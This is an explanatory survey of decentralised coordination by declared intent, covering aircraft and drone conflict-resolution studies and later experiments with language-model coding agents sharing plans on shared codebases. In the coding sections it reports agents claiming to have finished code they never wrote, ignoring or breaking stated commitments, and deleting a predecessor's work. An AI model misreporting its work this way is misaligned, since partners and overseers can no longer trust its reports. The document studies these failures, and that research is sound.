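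1. It broadcasts its identity, position and other data over a radio system that airliners already carry.
2. It ranks itself and its neighbours by a fixed policy.
3. It gives each possible manoeuvre a benefit score (selectability), which is higher the better the resulting route. This score also depends on what higher-ranked aircraft nearby would prefer.
4. It gives each manoeuvre a cost score (rejectability), which rises with the risk of collision. This score doesn't depend on what the others prefer.
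5. It carries out a manoeuvre whose benefit is worth its cost, then starts again.

Suppose a higher-ranked aircraft approaches from the right. If it prefers to fly straight on, the lower-ranked aircraft gives its highest benefit score to a right turn, which takes it behind the other. If the higher-ranked aircraft prefers to turn away, the lower-ranked one favours flying straight. This is an example of situational altruism. The lower-ranked aircraft needs to know what the other prefers, but if all the aircraft run the same program, it can work this out from the broadcast data, so no aircraft has to declare a plan.

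In simulations Stirling and colleagues published in 2008, aircraft flew at constant speed and could avoid each other only by changing heading. Even with only this choice, if 14 aircraft had three possible headings each, the lowest-ranked one would need a preference for each of about 1.6 million combinations of the other 13 aircraft's headings.

Masci and colleagues avoid this with two simplifications from *A satisficing approach to free flight* (Johnson, Hill and colleagues, 2005). An aircraft can treat all the others it sees as a single neighbour that summarises their choices. It can also ignore indirect influences, so if C adjusts to B and B adjusts to A, C doesn't have to trace A's influence through B. Masci and colleagues consider both safe. They add that unnecessary links between aircraft can do harm, because the links take time to compute and can lead to longer routes or complicated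 manoeuvres.

### Fourteen aircraft through one point

The Italian group tested the method in three kinds of two-dimensional traffic, so no aircraft could escape a conflict by climbing or descending.

| Scenario | Set-up | Losses of separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| choke point | up to 14 aircraft, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 50 nautical miles, each fly to the opposite side | none |
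| perpendicular flows | one stream flies left to right and another top to bottom | none, however many aircraft |
| random flights | up to 14 aircraft fly between random points in a square with sides of 100 nautical miles | none |

The choke point is the hardest of these to solve without a controller. If all 14 aircraft flew straight, each would come within five miles of its neighbours about 11 miles from the centre, and they would all reach the centre at once. They could stay apart by circling the centre farther out, like cars on a roundabout, but no aircraft has the job of organising this.

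Masci and colleagues report that the result holds for any number of aircraft in the perpendicular flows, as long as those in each stream start far enough apart, but efficiency fell as the streams grew. They don't compare the routes with the best conflict-free ones, so it is unclear how much time the aircraft lost by flying good-enough routes.

The random flights had about twice the average European traffic density of the time. More recent simulations are denser. Van Baardwijk's *iFly in BlueSky* (2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, simulates 35 to 45 aircraft at a single altitude in an area of the same size. The Italian researchers also built a three-dimensional version and ran it on traffic samples from ENAV, Italy's air traffic service provider. Nanni's *Satisficing game theory for distributed conflict resolution and traffic optimisation* (2007) presents the outcome as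 first results and a starting point for further work.

A few flawless runs provide little evidence about how often rare failures happen. Van Baardwijk cites an estimate that in controlled British airspace, about one aircraft in 10,000 comes closer to another than two-thirds of the required distance. To show with 95% confidence that a new method is at least as safe, a simulation would need about 30,000 independent flights without such an event. For the random flights, Masci and colleagues mention "several simulation runs" of up to 14 aircraft. They call the results encouraging and say that safety needs further study.

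### Bargaining over who turns

Aircraft can also bargain without any ranking, each starting from its own costs. *Conflict resolution in a decentralized air traffic concept of operation* (Genton, 2015) simulated aircraft that each try to minimise the cost of avoiding a conflict and don't know each other's costs or performance limits.

Each aircraft first offers routes it is ready to fly. It then works out which routes it would have to fly in response to the other's offer. If either aircraft's response would be better for it than its own offer, the two have an agreement. Otherwise, both offer routes that are worse for themselves and try again.

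Suppose two aircraft each start by offering to fly straight, which would not delay them. If one flies straight, the other has to make a 30-second detour, so neither accepts the other's offer. After a few rounds, each offers to make a slight turn that would delay it by 16 seconds. If one makes that turn, the other may need only a 14-second detour to stay clear, so it accepts.

The aircraft are maximisers in that each tries to minimise its own cost, but they stop at the first agreement instead of searching for the best joint plan. Their growing offers resemble the falling aspirations in Stimpson and Goodrich's learning rule.

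Genton tested the method on five hours of real traffic data from the airspace controlled from Indianapolis, with more than a thousand aircraft and more than 500 conflicts. The bargaining solved 93% of the conflicts. The aircraft would need some other method for the remaining 7%, which is at least 35 conflicts. The Italian group's result of zero losses is better, but the tests are too different to rank the two methods, because Genton used recorded traffic over a large area and the Italian results in the table come from artificial scenarios.

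### How far aircraft get without declaring intent

Aircraft that bargain have to exchange possible routes, but the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory studied how well aircraft could avoid each other if they shared only their positions and velocities. *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) distinguishes four levels of information about intent: none, the autopilot's current settings, the next point at which the aircraft will turn or change altitude, and the complete flight plan.

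Sharing more intent lets aircraft predict conflicts further ahead, but the data takes longer to send, and different manufacturers' flight computers may not be compatible. The intent can also be wrong, because the flight plan in the computer describes the aircraft's path only while the autopilot is following it, and a pilot may have set an altitude just as a reminder. Hoekstra therefore began without intent and planned to add it only if the aircraft needed it.

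When aircraft do not share their intent, each assumes that its neighbours will keep their present speed and heading. Hoekstra chose to have each aircraft look five minutes ahead for conflicts. Looking further ahead added little and could cause unnecessary manoeuvres. With less than about three minutes, airliners meeting head-on could not avoid each other with a turn comfortable for passengers. With the five-minute setting, an aircraft in simulated direct-route traffic based on busy Western European airspace detected a conflict only about once an hour.

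To resolve a conflict, the equipment treats the two aircraft somewhat like electric charges that repel each other. Suppose two aircraft are flying almost head-on at 480 knots and will pass three miles apart in five minutes. They must be at least five miles apart, so each calculates how to move two miles sideways in that time. This requires a sideways speed of 24 knots, or a turn of about three degrees. Each calculates its turn as if the other will do nothing, but the geometry sends them in opposite directions. The conflict therefore disappears after each has turned about a degree and a half, and both can stop turning. If they are exactly head-on, a special rule makes both turn right.

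This method uses no ranking or negotiation, because both aircraft give way. That was wasteful at the drones' crossing, where each drone had to take either a whole detour or none. Two aircraft avoid this waste when each can make half of the turn needed to keep them apart.

The laboratory then tested the system with airline pilots in a flight simulator. To give them enough conflicts, it tripled the traffic density and then tripled the conflict rate again, to about nine an hour. The pilots had most difficulty with aircraft that turned or levelled off unexpectedly. If an aircraft flying parallel to another turned towards it, the equipment could not predict the conflict until the turn had started. Pilots often radioed each other to ask what they intended to do, which Hoekstra took as a sign that they needed either intent information or a substitute for it.

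As a substitute, the laboratory chose a rule that forbids pilots to change speed or direction in a way that would cause a conflict within the look-ahead time. The cockpit display marks the forbidden headings, speeds and climb rates, and the pilot may choose any others. Pilots no longer need to know whether a neighbouring aircraft plans to turn, because it may not turn if that would create a conflict. They therefore know something about what other aircraft will do without receiving any messages about their plans.

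According to Hoekstra, the simulator trials indicated that aircraft could fly safely this way, though sharing intent might still make traffic more efficient. The rule depends on every aircraft obeying it, and one that is avoiding a storm or handling an emergency might not be able to.

### What declared intent adds

Van Baardwijk compared the Dutch method with Autonomous Aircraft Advanced (A3), a more recent method from the European research project iFly. In A3, every aircraft broadcasts its planned route. When an aircraft detects a conflict well in advance, it plans a detour and broadcasts its new route if it has lower priority than the other aircraft. Priority depends mainly on how far each aircraft still has to fly.

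| | A3 | Dutch method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| information used | planned routes | positions and velocities |
| detects conflicts up to | 10 minutes ahead | 5 minutes ahead |
| who gives way | lower-priority aircraft, or both if less than 3 minutes remain | both |
| manoeuvres | turns | turns and speed changes |
| losses of separation | fewer | more |
| closer than two-thirds of the minimum | sometimes | never |
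| main cost | longer routes | longer flight times |

A3 led to far fewer conflicts and losses of separation at all three traffic densities. It was also less likely to create new conflicts while solving old ones. But its failures were severe. Aircraft came closer than two-thirds of the required distance more than thirty times as often as van Baardwijk would expect from the estimate for British airspace. An earlier safety evaluation of A3 had not found this, and van Baardwijk suspects this is because the method was programmed differently in the two studies.

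The better results can't all be credited to declared intent. A3 also looks further ahead, uses priorities and avoids conflicts without slowing aircraft down. The Dutch method's speed reductions kept aircraft in the measured area for longer, so it had to handle denser traffic than A3. Van Baardwijk ran each scenario only once per method, without wind, and assumed that every aircraft always had everyone else's latest route.

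In a small test in the thesis, the two methods divided the extra distance differently among the aircraft. Eight aircraft started on a circle with a radius of 100 nautical miles and flew to the opposite side, much like the Italian choke point. With A3, the aircraft with the highest priority flew straight across and the one with the lowest made a large detour, whereas with the Dutch method all eight flew equal distances. As a safeguard, A3 raises the priority of low-priority aircraft that can't find a conflict-free route, so that others have to make room.

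*The Effect of Intent on Conflict Detection and Resolution* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2020) examines another weakness of declared intent. An aircraft that swerves to avoid a conflict leaves the route it has broadcast, so its declaration becomes outdated just when nearby aircraft most need to predict its path.

The simulations had up to 148 delivery drones in the air at once, which had to stay 200 metres apart and changed heading several times per flight. One version of the software used only present positions and velocities. Another made each drone avoid both its neighbour's current path and the path the neighbour had declared. A third used the neighbour's declared path until the neighbour had to avoid a conflict, then switched to the neighbour's present velocity. Avoiding both paths is the most cautious approach, but it rules out more velocities and may leave a drone with none,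 in which case the software went back to using present velocity alone.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that combining intent with current velocity improved overall safety. Intent revealed conflicts that would arise after a planned turn, and current velocity protected against drones that had left their planned path.

However, better predictions don't always lead to better avoidance. *Intent-Based CD&R* reports on simulated drones in low-level city airspace with routes at right angles. Drones that used declared routes had far fewer false alarms and, when they predicted further ahead, detected conflicts earlier. But drones that didn't use declared routes had fewer losses of separation. A drone that detects a conflict still needs a good rule for resolving it, and may have little room to turn.

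### When each aircraft expects the other to give way

Satisficing aircraft also depend on information to work out who ranks higher. Masci and colleagues identify two unstated assumptions in the method. The information has to be consistent, so that no two aircraft have contradictory data about a third, and fresh, so that it matches each aircraft's current state. If aircraft simply broadcast their data, both assumptions hold only if they exchange it at fixed times and no message is lost. Real radio doesn't meet these conditions. For example, messages can be lost when two aircraft transmit at overlapping times.

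The drones at the crossing show what can go wrong. Suppose the drone with less battery charge ranks higher and the other has to give way. Drone A has 40% left. Drone B reported 45% a while ago and has since dropped to 38%, but its latest message never reached A.

| | A's information | B's information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's charge | 40% | 40% |
| B's charge | 45% (outdated) | 38% |
| higher rank | A | B |
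| who should give way | B | A |

Each drone concludes that the other must detour. Each still counts the risk of collision against a route, but will underestimate that risk if it expects the other to move out of the way. Masci and colleagues warn that two aircraft could collide this way if one loses radio contact, even briefly, before they reconcile their information.

Both drones could also give way by mistake. If B had reported 38% and then changed its battery for one with 45%, and A had missed the update, each drone would rank itself below the other and detour. This wastes time but is safe at this crossing. In other encounters, two aircraft that both swerve can swerve into each other's path.

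For the ranking, using the same number matters more than using a current one. If B had ranked itself by the 45% it last reported instead of its actual 38%, both drones would have ranked A first and crossed safely. Position does need to be current, because two aircraft that agree on where a third was a minute ago can still fly into it.

### Agreeing on a ranking

Masci and colleagues propose adding agreement protocols so that all the aircraft use the same information. The simplest settles a yes-or-no question. If all the reliable aircraft start with the same answer, they agree on it. A second protocol uses the first to agree on any kind of value, such as a ranking. If the aircraft can't agree, they all adopt the same default value. A third sends a message to the whole group so that either everyone receives it or everyone knows it failed.

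The aircraft would use these protocols to agree on which aircraft belong to the local group, how they rank, and which are in the neighbouring groups. A strict version of the ranking service gives every aircraft in the group the same ranking of its members, while a weaker version guarantees this only for a majority. In a group of 14, that majority could be eight aircraft, and one of them could still meet one of the other six and disagree about which should turn.

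The protocols work as long as not too many senders are faulty. A sender counts as faulty if its message gets lost or arrives with altered contents, whether because of interference or because somebody wants to cause trouble. To tolerate f faulty senders in each round of messages, the group needs

n = 3f + 1

aircraft. Four aircraft can therefore tolerate one faulty sender, seven can tolerate two and 13 can tolerate four. The 14 aircraft at the choke point could also tolerate four, and these could be different aircraft in each round.

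A simple voting rule shows where this limit comes from. Suppose an aircraft accepts a ranking only if ten of the 14 report it. Any two groups of ten share at least six members, and at most four of those are faulty. For two aircraft to accept different rankings, at least two reliable aircraft would have to report both, which reliable aircraft don't do. With five faulty senders, only nine aircraft would be reliable, so the rule could require no more than nine matching reports. Two groups of nine may share only four members, and all four could be faulty, so two aircraft could accept different rankings.

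By the same formula, two or three aircraft can't tolerate any faulty sender. This is a serious limitation because many conflicts involve just two aircraft, which can't outvote a bad message unless enough other aircraft are in radio range to take part.

The drones can also agree on a false report. If B has 45% of its charge left but reports 30% to every drone, the protocol works as designed and every drone ranks B first. The protocol protects the group from messages that differ between recipients, but B sends every drone the same message. Preventing false reports requires inspections or incentives.

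When Masci and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tested the decision method and the agreement protocols only separately. Masci and colleagues were still combining the two in OMNeT++, a program that simulates communication networks. Existing protocols took hundreds of milliseconds over wireless links. An airliner flies about 250 metres a second, so such a delay matters little if the conflict is minutes away. Those protocols relied on dependable connections between pairs of computers, and Masci and colleagues expected versions designed for shared radio channels to perform much better.

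### When messages arrive late or not at all

In *Modelling and Evaluation of a Game-Theory Approach for Airborne Conflict Resolution*, Masci and Tedeschi (2009) then used OMNeT++ to test how dependable the decision method is when the radio link loses messages. They describe their results as preliminary.

Sabet's *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) is a much larger study of unreliable radio, using drones and a different decision method. Each drone broadcasts its position and short-term plan ten times a second. It sends separate messages when it needs an agreement, for example to propose that another drone give way, to commit to a manoeuvre or to call it off. Every plan and commitment expires after a short time. If a drone gets no answer to a proposal, it relies on what it can predict from the regular broadcasts. It also keeps an emergency collision-avoidance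 system in reserve. The design makes drones more cautious as their information gets older.

Sabet flew six drones with real radios and simulated denser traffic. With 50 drones per square kilometre, 82–85% of messages got through. This fell to 55–60% with 150 drones and to 31% with 250. Messages also arrived late. In the worst radio conditions, about three-quarters missed their quarter-second deadline, even at 50 drones per square kilometre. A late message can be worse than a missing one if the receiver treats it as current.

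The clearest evidence that sharing information helps comes from tests that ran the same controller with and without radio messages. With poor sensors and 150 drones per square kilometre, drones without messages lost track of each other 14,636 times and had about 21 conflicts. With messages, they lost track 201 times and had one conflict. Another test added uncooperative aircraft to traffic of 50 drones per square kilometre. Drones that relied only on plans coordinated through a central service had 42 conflicts with these intruders. A local controller without messages cut this to six and adding messages cut it to zero, so most of the improvement came from letting drones react locally.

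Sharing plans didn't always make traffic faster. At 150 drones per square kilometre with good radio conditions, drones that shared plans completed 853 operations an hour, compared with 1,152 under central planning, although they avoided an average wait of over two minutes. The benefits were also smaller in crowded places. Around a landing pad with unpredictable delays, sharing plans increased the closest distance between two drones from 0.65 metres to almost 13 metres at the lower density. At the higher density, drones still came within a metre of each other and often blocked one another completely.

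Sabet also tested the drones against an attacker who forged messages and replayed recorded ones. In one test, drones that checked each message's authenticity rejected all 166,744 invalid messages. Without the check, they accepted 163,874. Like the agreement protocols, an authenticity check can't detect a false plan from a genuine sender.

Even a simulation on this scale depends on its model of the world. Sabet estimated radio reception in New York and Los Angeles from the shapes of the buildings rather than measuring it, and warns that the density limits may differ for other equipment and traffic. In all these simulations, the experimenters also chose the software, and all the drones and aircraft except deliberate intruders and attackers report honestly and give way when the rules require it. In real airspace, competing companies would choose the software, and a company whose aircraft kept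 ranking low would have to fly longer routes, as the lowest-priority aircraft did in van Baardwijk's test. The simulations can't show whether such a company would keep reporting honestly.

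## Experiments: AI agents that tell each other their plans

The simulated aircraft handled declared intent exactly as programmed. Agents based on large language models are less predictable because they choose for themselves what to announce, when to read each other's messages and whether to stick to what they announced. Researchers have mostly tested them on programming tasks, because agents that share a codebase often interfere with each other's work and automated tests can check whether the combined program works.

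Programmers usually work on separate copies of a codebase and merge their changes afterwards with a tool such as Git. Git automatically combines changes to different parts of a file, but reports a merge conflict if programmers have changed the same lines in different ways. Changes can merge without a conflict and still not work together, for example if one programmer renames a function and the other's new code uses the old name.

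### One feature each

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents each add one feature to the same real open-source codebase. The features average about 52 changed lines. The researchers chose features that affect the same code, but checked that they could work together. In 77% of the tasks, the researchers' own separate solutions for the two features conflicted.

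Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can't see its partner's changes, but it can send messages in ordinary language at any time, and the partner receives them before its next step. Both agents are told in their instructions that their changes will be merged and that they should avoid conflicts by naming the exact lines they will edit.

When the agents have finished, the researchers merge the two copies. If an ordinary merge doesn't give a working program, they try keeping both agents' lines, and then use a small language model they trained to fix trivial conflicts. A pair solves the task only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. The tests act as a fixed acceptance limit, since any program that passes is good enough, however clumsy its code. This standard is stricter than the one in the aircraft simulations, where aircraft only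 had to stay apart, because two coding agents can avoid every merge conflict and still fail the tests.

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
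| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

With the two strongest models, pairs of agents solved just over a quarter of the tasks, while a single agent solved nearly half. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination only when the programming is easy.

For a revised version of their paper, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues had pairs of human developers work under the same constraints to check whether the tasks are simply harder to do in two separate copies. The human pairs solved nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents, so working in separate copies doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. Weak programming doesn't either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

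Larger groups did worse. On 46 relatively easy tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. Some decline is expected, because more features have to work. If each feature worked or failed independently, the two-agent result would imply an 83% success rate per feature, and therefore 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were lower, so each extra agent seems to have made the others' work harder. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of embodied agents such as robots, found a much smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

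### Fewer conflicts but no more working programs

To measure the effect of messaging, Khatua and colleagues repeated the tasks with it switched off. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, messages |
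| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 17% | 27% | 26% |

The scoring accounts for part of this. With an ordinary merge, pairs that could talk succeeded more often. The researchers' repair steps then fixed many of the conflicts that talking would have prevented, and the advantage disappeared. Agents without such repair tools would probably gain more from messages than the final scores suggest.

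Agents also spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and progress updates. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers than pairs that had them (an average of 32.6, against 22.5) and sent more plans per question (about 2, against 1.3).

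Easier tasks alone don't explain the difference, which was significant at seven of eight levels of difficulty. But the agents chose whether to start with a plan, and pairs that did may have been more careful in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that agents should always declare their plans first. Khatua and colleagues make a similar point about questions, which they regard as a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Researchers could find out whether planning first helps by requiring half the pairs, chosen at random, to start with a plan.

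### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the gap between conflicts and success by distinguishing spatial coordination, in which agents agree on who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, in which they agree on what the code should do. Their agents were fairly good at spatial coordination but neglected semantic coordination.

One failed run shows the difference. The agents were extending Jinja, a program that fills in templates for web pages and other documents. One of its functions groups items, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option for whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and agent 2 had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the first few lines of that function, so agents that worked without talking would almost certainly cause a merge conflict.

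The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They identified the shared lines and agreed on the order of the two options. To prevent a merge conflict, agent 2 put both options into its own copy. But it reported that agent 1's option was on by default, when the correct default was off. Agent 1 had mentioned the correct setting, but neither agent checked that they meant the same thing, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues think a single message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure.

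At the drones' crossing, A needed only the word "direct" to tell B everything about its action that affected B. The Jinja agents told each other which lines they would edit, but each also needed to know what code the other would write there.

The instructions may have encouraged this failure. They included several requests for line numbers and a long description of merge conflicts, but no request to compare default settings or other details of behaviour. Khatua and colleagues had refined the instructions by studying earlier failures, and report that rewording brought only marginal gains. Since most of their changes targeted overlapping edits, instructions about behaviour might still help more.

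### Declarations that were ignored or not kept

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| expectation: an agent ignores what its partner has announced | 42% | A and B explain how A's code will use a function that B is adding, but A then writes its code as if B's function won't exist |
| commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | an agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it finished, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
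| communication: the agents fail to exchange information they need | 26% | an agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs. With a sample this small, the true share of expectation failures could be from about 29% to 56%, so the ranking of the three causes is uncertain.

The expectation failures fit the theory of declared intent least well, because the theory assumes that an agent will use a declaration it receives. In these runs, the sender declared its plan clearly, but the receiver acted as if it had not received the declaration.

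In the commitment failures, the declaration was false, but the agents had no reason to deceive each other. Both needed the merged program to work, so a false report would hurt the sender as much as its partner. These failures therefore look like incompetence, unlike the deliberate misreporting that other experiments provoke by giving agents something to gain from it, though the effect on the partner is the same. In one run, an agent announced that it had added two settings to a piece of code, but the merged code contained only one, and the program crashed when it tried to use the other.

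The partner couldn't check such claims because it had no access to the sender's copy. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this problem worse. Developers train language models to be wary of claims without evidence, since users may try to mislead the models. The same caution could lead an agent to disregard a truthful report from its partner. Khatua and colleagues didn't test this idea, and it doesn't explain every case, since some agents believed false reports too readily.

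They suggest that agents make declarations a partner can check, for example by pasting the exact first line of a new function into a message. Some developers go further and have software enforce the declarations, as in *Claim Plane* (2026), a design that controls which parts of a codebase each agent may change.

Successful pairs already did something similar, though rarely. In some pairs, the agents divided the work and both confirmed the division. Other pairs gave each agent its own block of lines. In the most effective negotiations, one agent described two complete ways of dividing the work and the other picked one. This resembles satisficing, since the second agent only had to find an acceptable option.

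### Newer models

The gap between one agent and two has narrowed. In May 2026 results on the benchmark's website (CooperBench, 2026), a single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 56% of the tasks and a pair solved 51%. That gap of 5 percentage points compares with 20 for GPT-5. The newer model may not be the only reason, because the agents could now also fetch each other's code through Git and ran in a different software environment.

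*Relic* (2026) found that 111 of the benchmark's 652 tasks were definitely defective, and it excluded 183 under its strictest rule. On the remaining 469 tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent solved 66% and a pair solved 59%. The defects therefore lowered both scores but didn't create the gap between them.

With access to each other's code, agents no longer had to rely on a partner's word, but in 32% of the tasks both members of a pair submitted identical changes. According to CooperBench, each had copied from the other until only one of the two features was left. Most failures (72%) happened because the merged code was too broken for any tests to run, rather than because of errors in a feature's logic.

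Teams in which one agent led the other did better than a single agent, solving 61% of the tasks. The two agents shared a task list and a page for notes, and the leader merged both features into a single program before submitting it. These teams took a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds, almost a minute longer than the pairs. The leader typically spent half of the team's total time working alone after the other agent had finished.

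The shared task list and notes seem to have helped. On a sample of 50 tasks, the full team solved 31. Teams without the task list, which agents use to claim jobs, solved 20 of 48, and teams without the notes solved 15 of 46. A further rule requiring the leader to keep the task list up to date brought no benefit. When CooperBench dropped that rule and reran all the tasks, the success rate was 62%.

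Newer models can also coordinate without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared store where they could leave each other information. Agents using GPT-6 Astra and agents using GPT-5.4 each coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds, but those using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 26 of 49. In the main study, the differences arose mostly because some agents wrote nothing in the store, and less because others failed to read it. Agents also did better if they checked the store again after their partner had written something.

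### Agents with different principals

CooperBench's agents know that they are teammates, but in a large company, two developers may send their agents to work on the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) studied this situation with ParallACT, a set of 155 tasks in which two agents receive separate requests from different principals.

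In 85 of the tasks, which the researchers call contradictory, both requests require changes to the same code. One example involves a function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a program for managing computers. The first request is to reject names with non-English characters and certain reserved words. The second is to add an option that accepts names containing dots. A single function can do both, so the requests don't contradict each other. But if each agent rewrites the function for its own request, nobody can simply merge the two versions.

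The other 70 tasks are complementary, which means one agent's code has to use the output of the other's. In one, the first agent writes code that recognises a network switch and gives it a standard label, and the second writes code that reads the label and identifies the switch's software. Their changes can merge cleanly and still fail if the agents use different labels.

Mediratta and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They varied what the agents knew about each other and how they could communicate. They measured cost by counting tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes), weighting them by price, and comparing the result with the cost of one agent handling both requests.

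| Setting | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| aware of each other, no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| free messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
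| plans first, in a shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| plans first, with separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| messages, and each knows the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Two unaware agents did far worse than one agent given both requests, particularly on contradictory tasks. Lack of programming skill can't explain this. In another setting, where each agent could run the tests for its own request while it worked, each met its own request 98% of the time, but the merged program met both requests only 38% of the time. A single agent that could run both sets of tests succeeded in 98% of the contradictory tasks.

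The "plans first" settings come closest to declared intent as the theory describes it. Each agent had instructions to send its plan before starting, then read its partner's, report every significant change, and confirm its assumptions before finishing. With separate inboxes, this raised the success rate on contradictory tasks from 16% to 32%. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only eight more tasks out of 50, at nearly twice the cost.

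Results from three open-weight models, each tested on all 155 tasks in two software environments, suggest that declaring plans helps modestly. When agents declared plans and had separate inboxes, the average success rate rose from 19% to 28% on contradictory tasks and from 53% to 64% on complementary ones. But requiring agents to declare plans first made little difference compared with letting them use messages as they liked. When agents used a shared file, success rates on contradictory tasks averaged 27% with required plans and 24% with free messaging. On complementary tasks, the averages were 64% and 66%, respectively.

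Taking turns worked much better than working at the same time and cost little more. The second agent starts from the code the first has already written, so it doesn't have to trust a declaration. Mediratta and colleagues don't regard this as a general solution, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for 99 others.

The agents that took turns could also ruin each other's work. On contradictory tasks, the next agent removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23% of handovers. Across both kinds of task, this rate rose from 15% to 30% when agents could see the history of who had changed what, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to fall. The agents could see what their predecessor had done but didn't know its goal, and they often seem to have taken its changes for a failed attempt at their own request.

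### Agreed designs that still failed

Mediratta and colleagues also examined what Claude Opus 4.8's agents wrote to each other and when they read it. The conversations were mostly to the point, with agents discussing the code they had to share in 88% of contradictory runs and 76% of complementary ones. By contrast, the older models in CooperBench often sent vague or repetitive messages.

Timing was a bigger problem. Most agents sent a message before they began editing, but their partners left about a third of all messages unread and read only about 22% before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the partner had finished. The messaging tool probably contributed, because agents had to run a command to fetch their messages and mostly did so at the start and end of their work. CooperBench delivered messages automatically, but its agents still often ignored them, so automatic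 delivery wouldn't completely fix the problem.

Pairs agreed on specific names, data formats or a division of the work in 59% of contradictory runs and 74% of complementary ones. They did so more often when instructed to share plans first.

| | Solved with an agreement | Solved without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contradictory tasks | 36% | 24% |
| complementary tasks | 75% | 57% |

However, 61% of the contradictory runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. In some of these, both agents wrote the design they had agreed on but used different variable names or quotation marks, so Git treated the two versions as conflicting. In others, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code. Unlike in CooperBench, where agents broke their promises, many of these failures happened even though the agents tried to do what they had said.

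An agreed design therefore isn't yet a joint plan, because two agents that agree on a function still have to decide which of them will write it. When each agent knew the other's request, the agents named one of them to write the disputed code in 85% of the contradictory conversations. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% when neither agent took responsibility. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did everything and the other withdrew, which solves the problem by going back to a single agent.

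When the agents had separate inboxes and told each other their plans first, they solved 32% of the contradictory tasks. When they also knew each other's requests, they solved 56%. These results seem to contradict the idea that agents need to know only each other's actions, not the reasons for them. An agent that knows what its partner has to achieve can fill in details that a message leaves out and offer to do part of the partner's work.

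But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the other agent's request. The agents in the last row of the table also learned that somebody would merge their work and that both requests had to work afterwards. They were told to solve the two requests jointly, and they could wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Any of these changes might have helped. A fairer test would give the agents the same instructions and waiting command in both settings, and reveal the partner's request in only one.

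The ParallACT agents had different principals but little to gain from lying, since a false plan could make their own feature fail too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested self-interested language-model agents that could profit from breaking an agreement. These agents cooperated better when they could make contracts, especially contracts that could be run as computer programs.

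### Marking a path through a maze

A person working with an AI agent may want to tell it what to do next instead of announcing their own plan. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, tested whether such requests work better when they cover several steps. In their paper, "intent" means the squares a player would like its partner to visit, so the messages are requests, not declared intent.

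In their game, two players move a single token through a maze to a goal that both can see. Each player has a different set of walls and can't see the partner's. Only one player controls the token at a time. A player who gets stuck has to hand over control, but can first mark a path for the partner to follow.

The agent chooses its moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game. It adds a bonus whenever one of its own moves lands on a square that its partner has marked. For a path of m squares, the bonus for square i is

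λ^(m−i)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the path has three squares, the bonuses are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The last square is worth the most, so the agent may take a shortcut to it if the shortcut saves enough moves. Each move costs 1, so no single bonus is worth more than a move.

The agent learns where its partner's walls are from the partner's actual moves rather than from the marked path, because Chen and colleagues consider a partner's actions more reliable than its declared intent.

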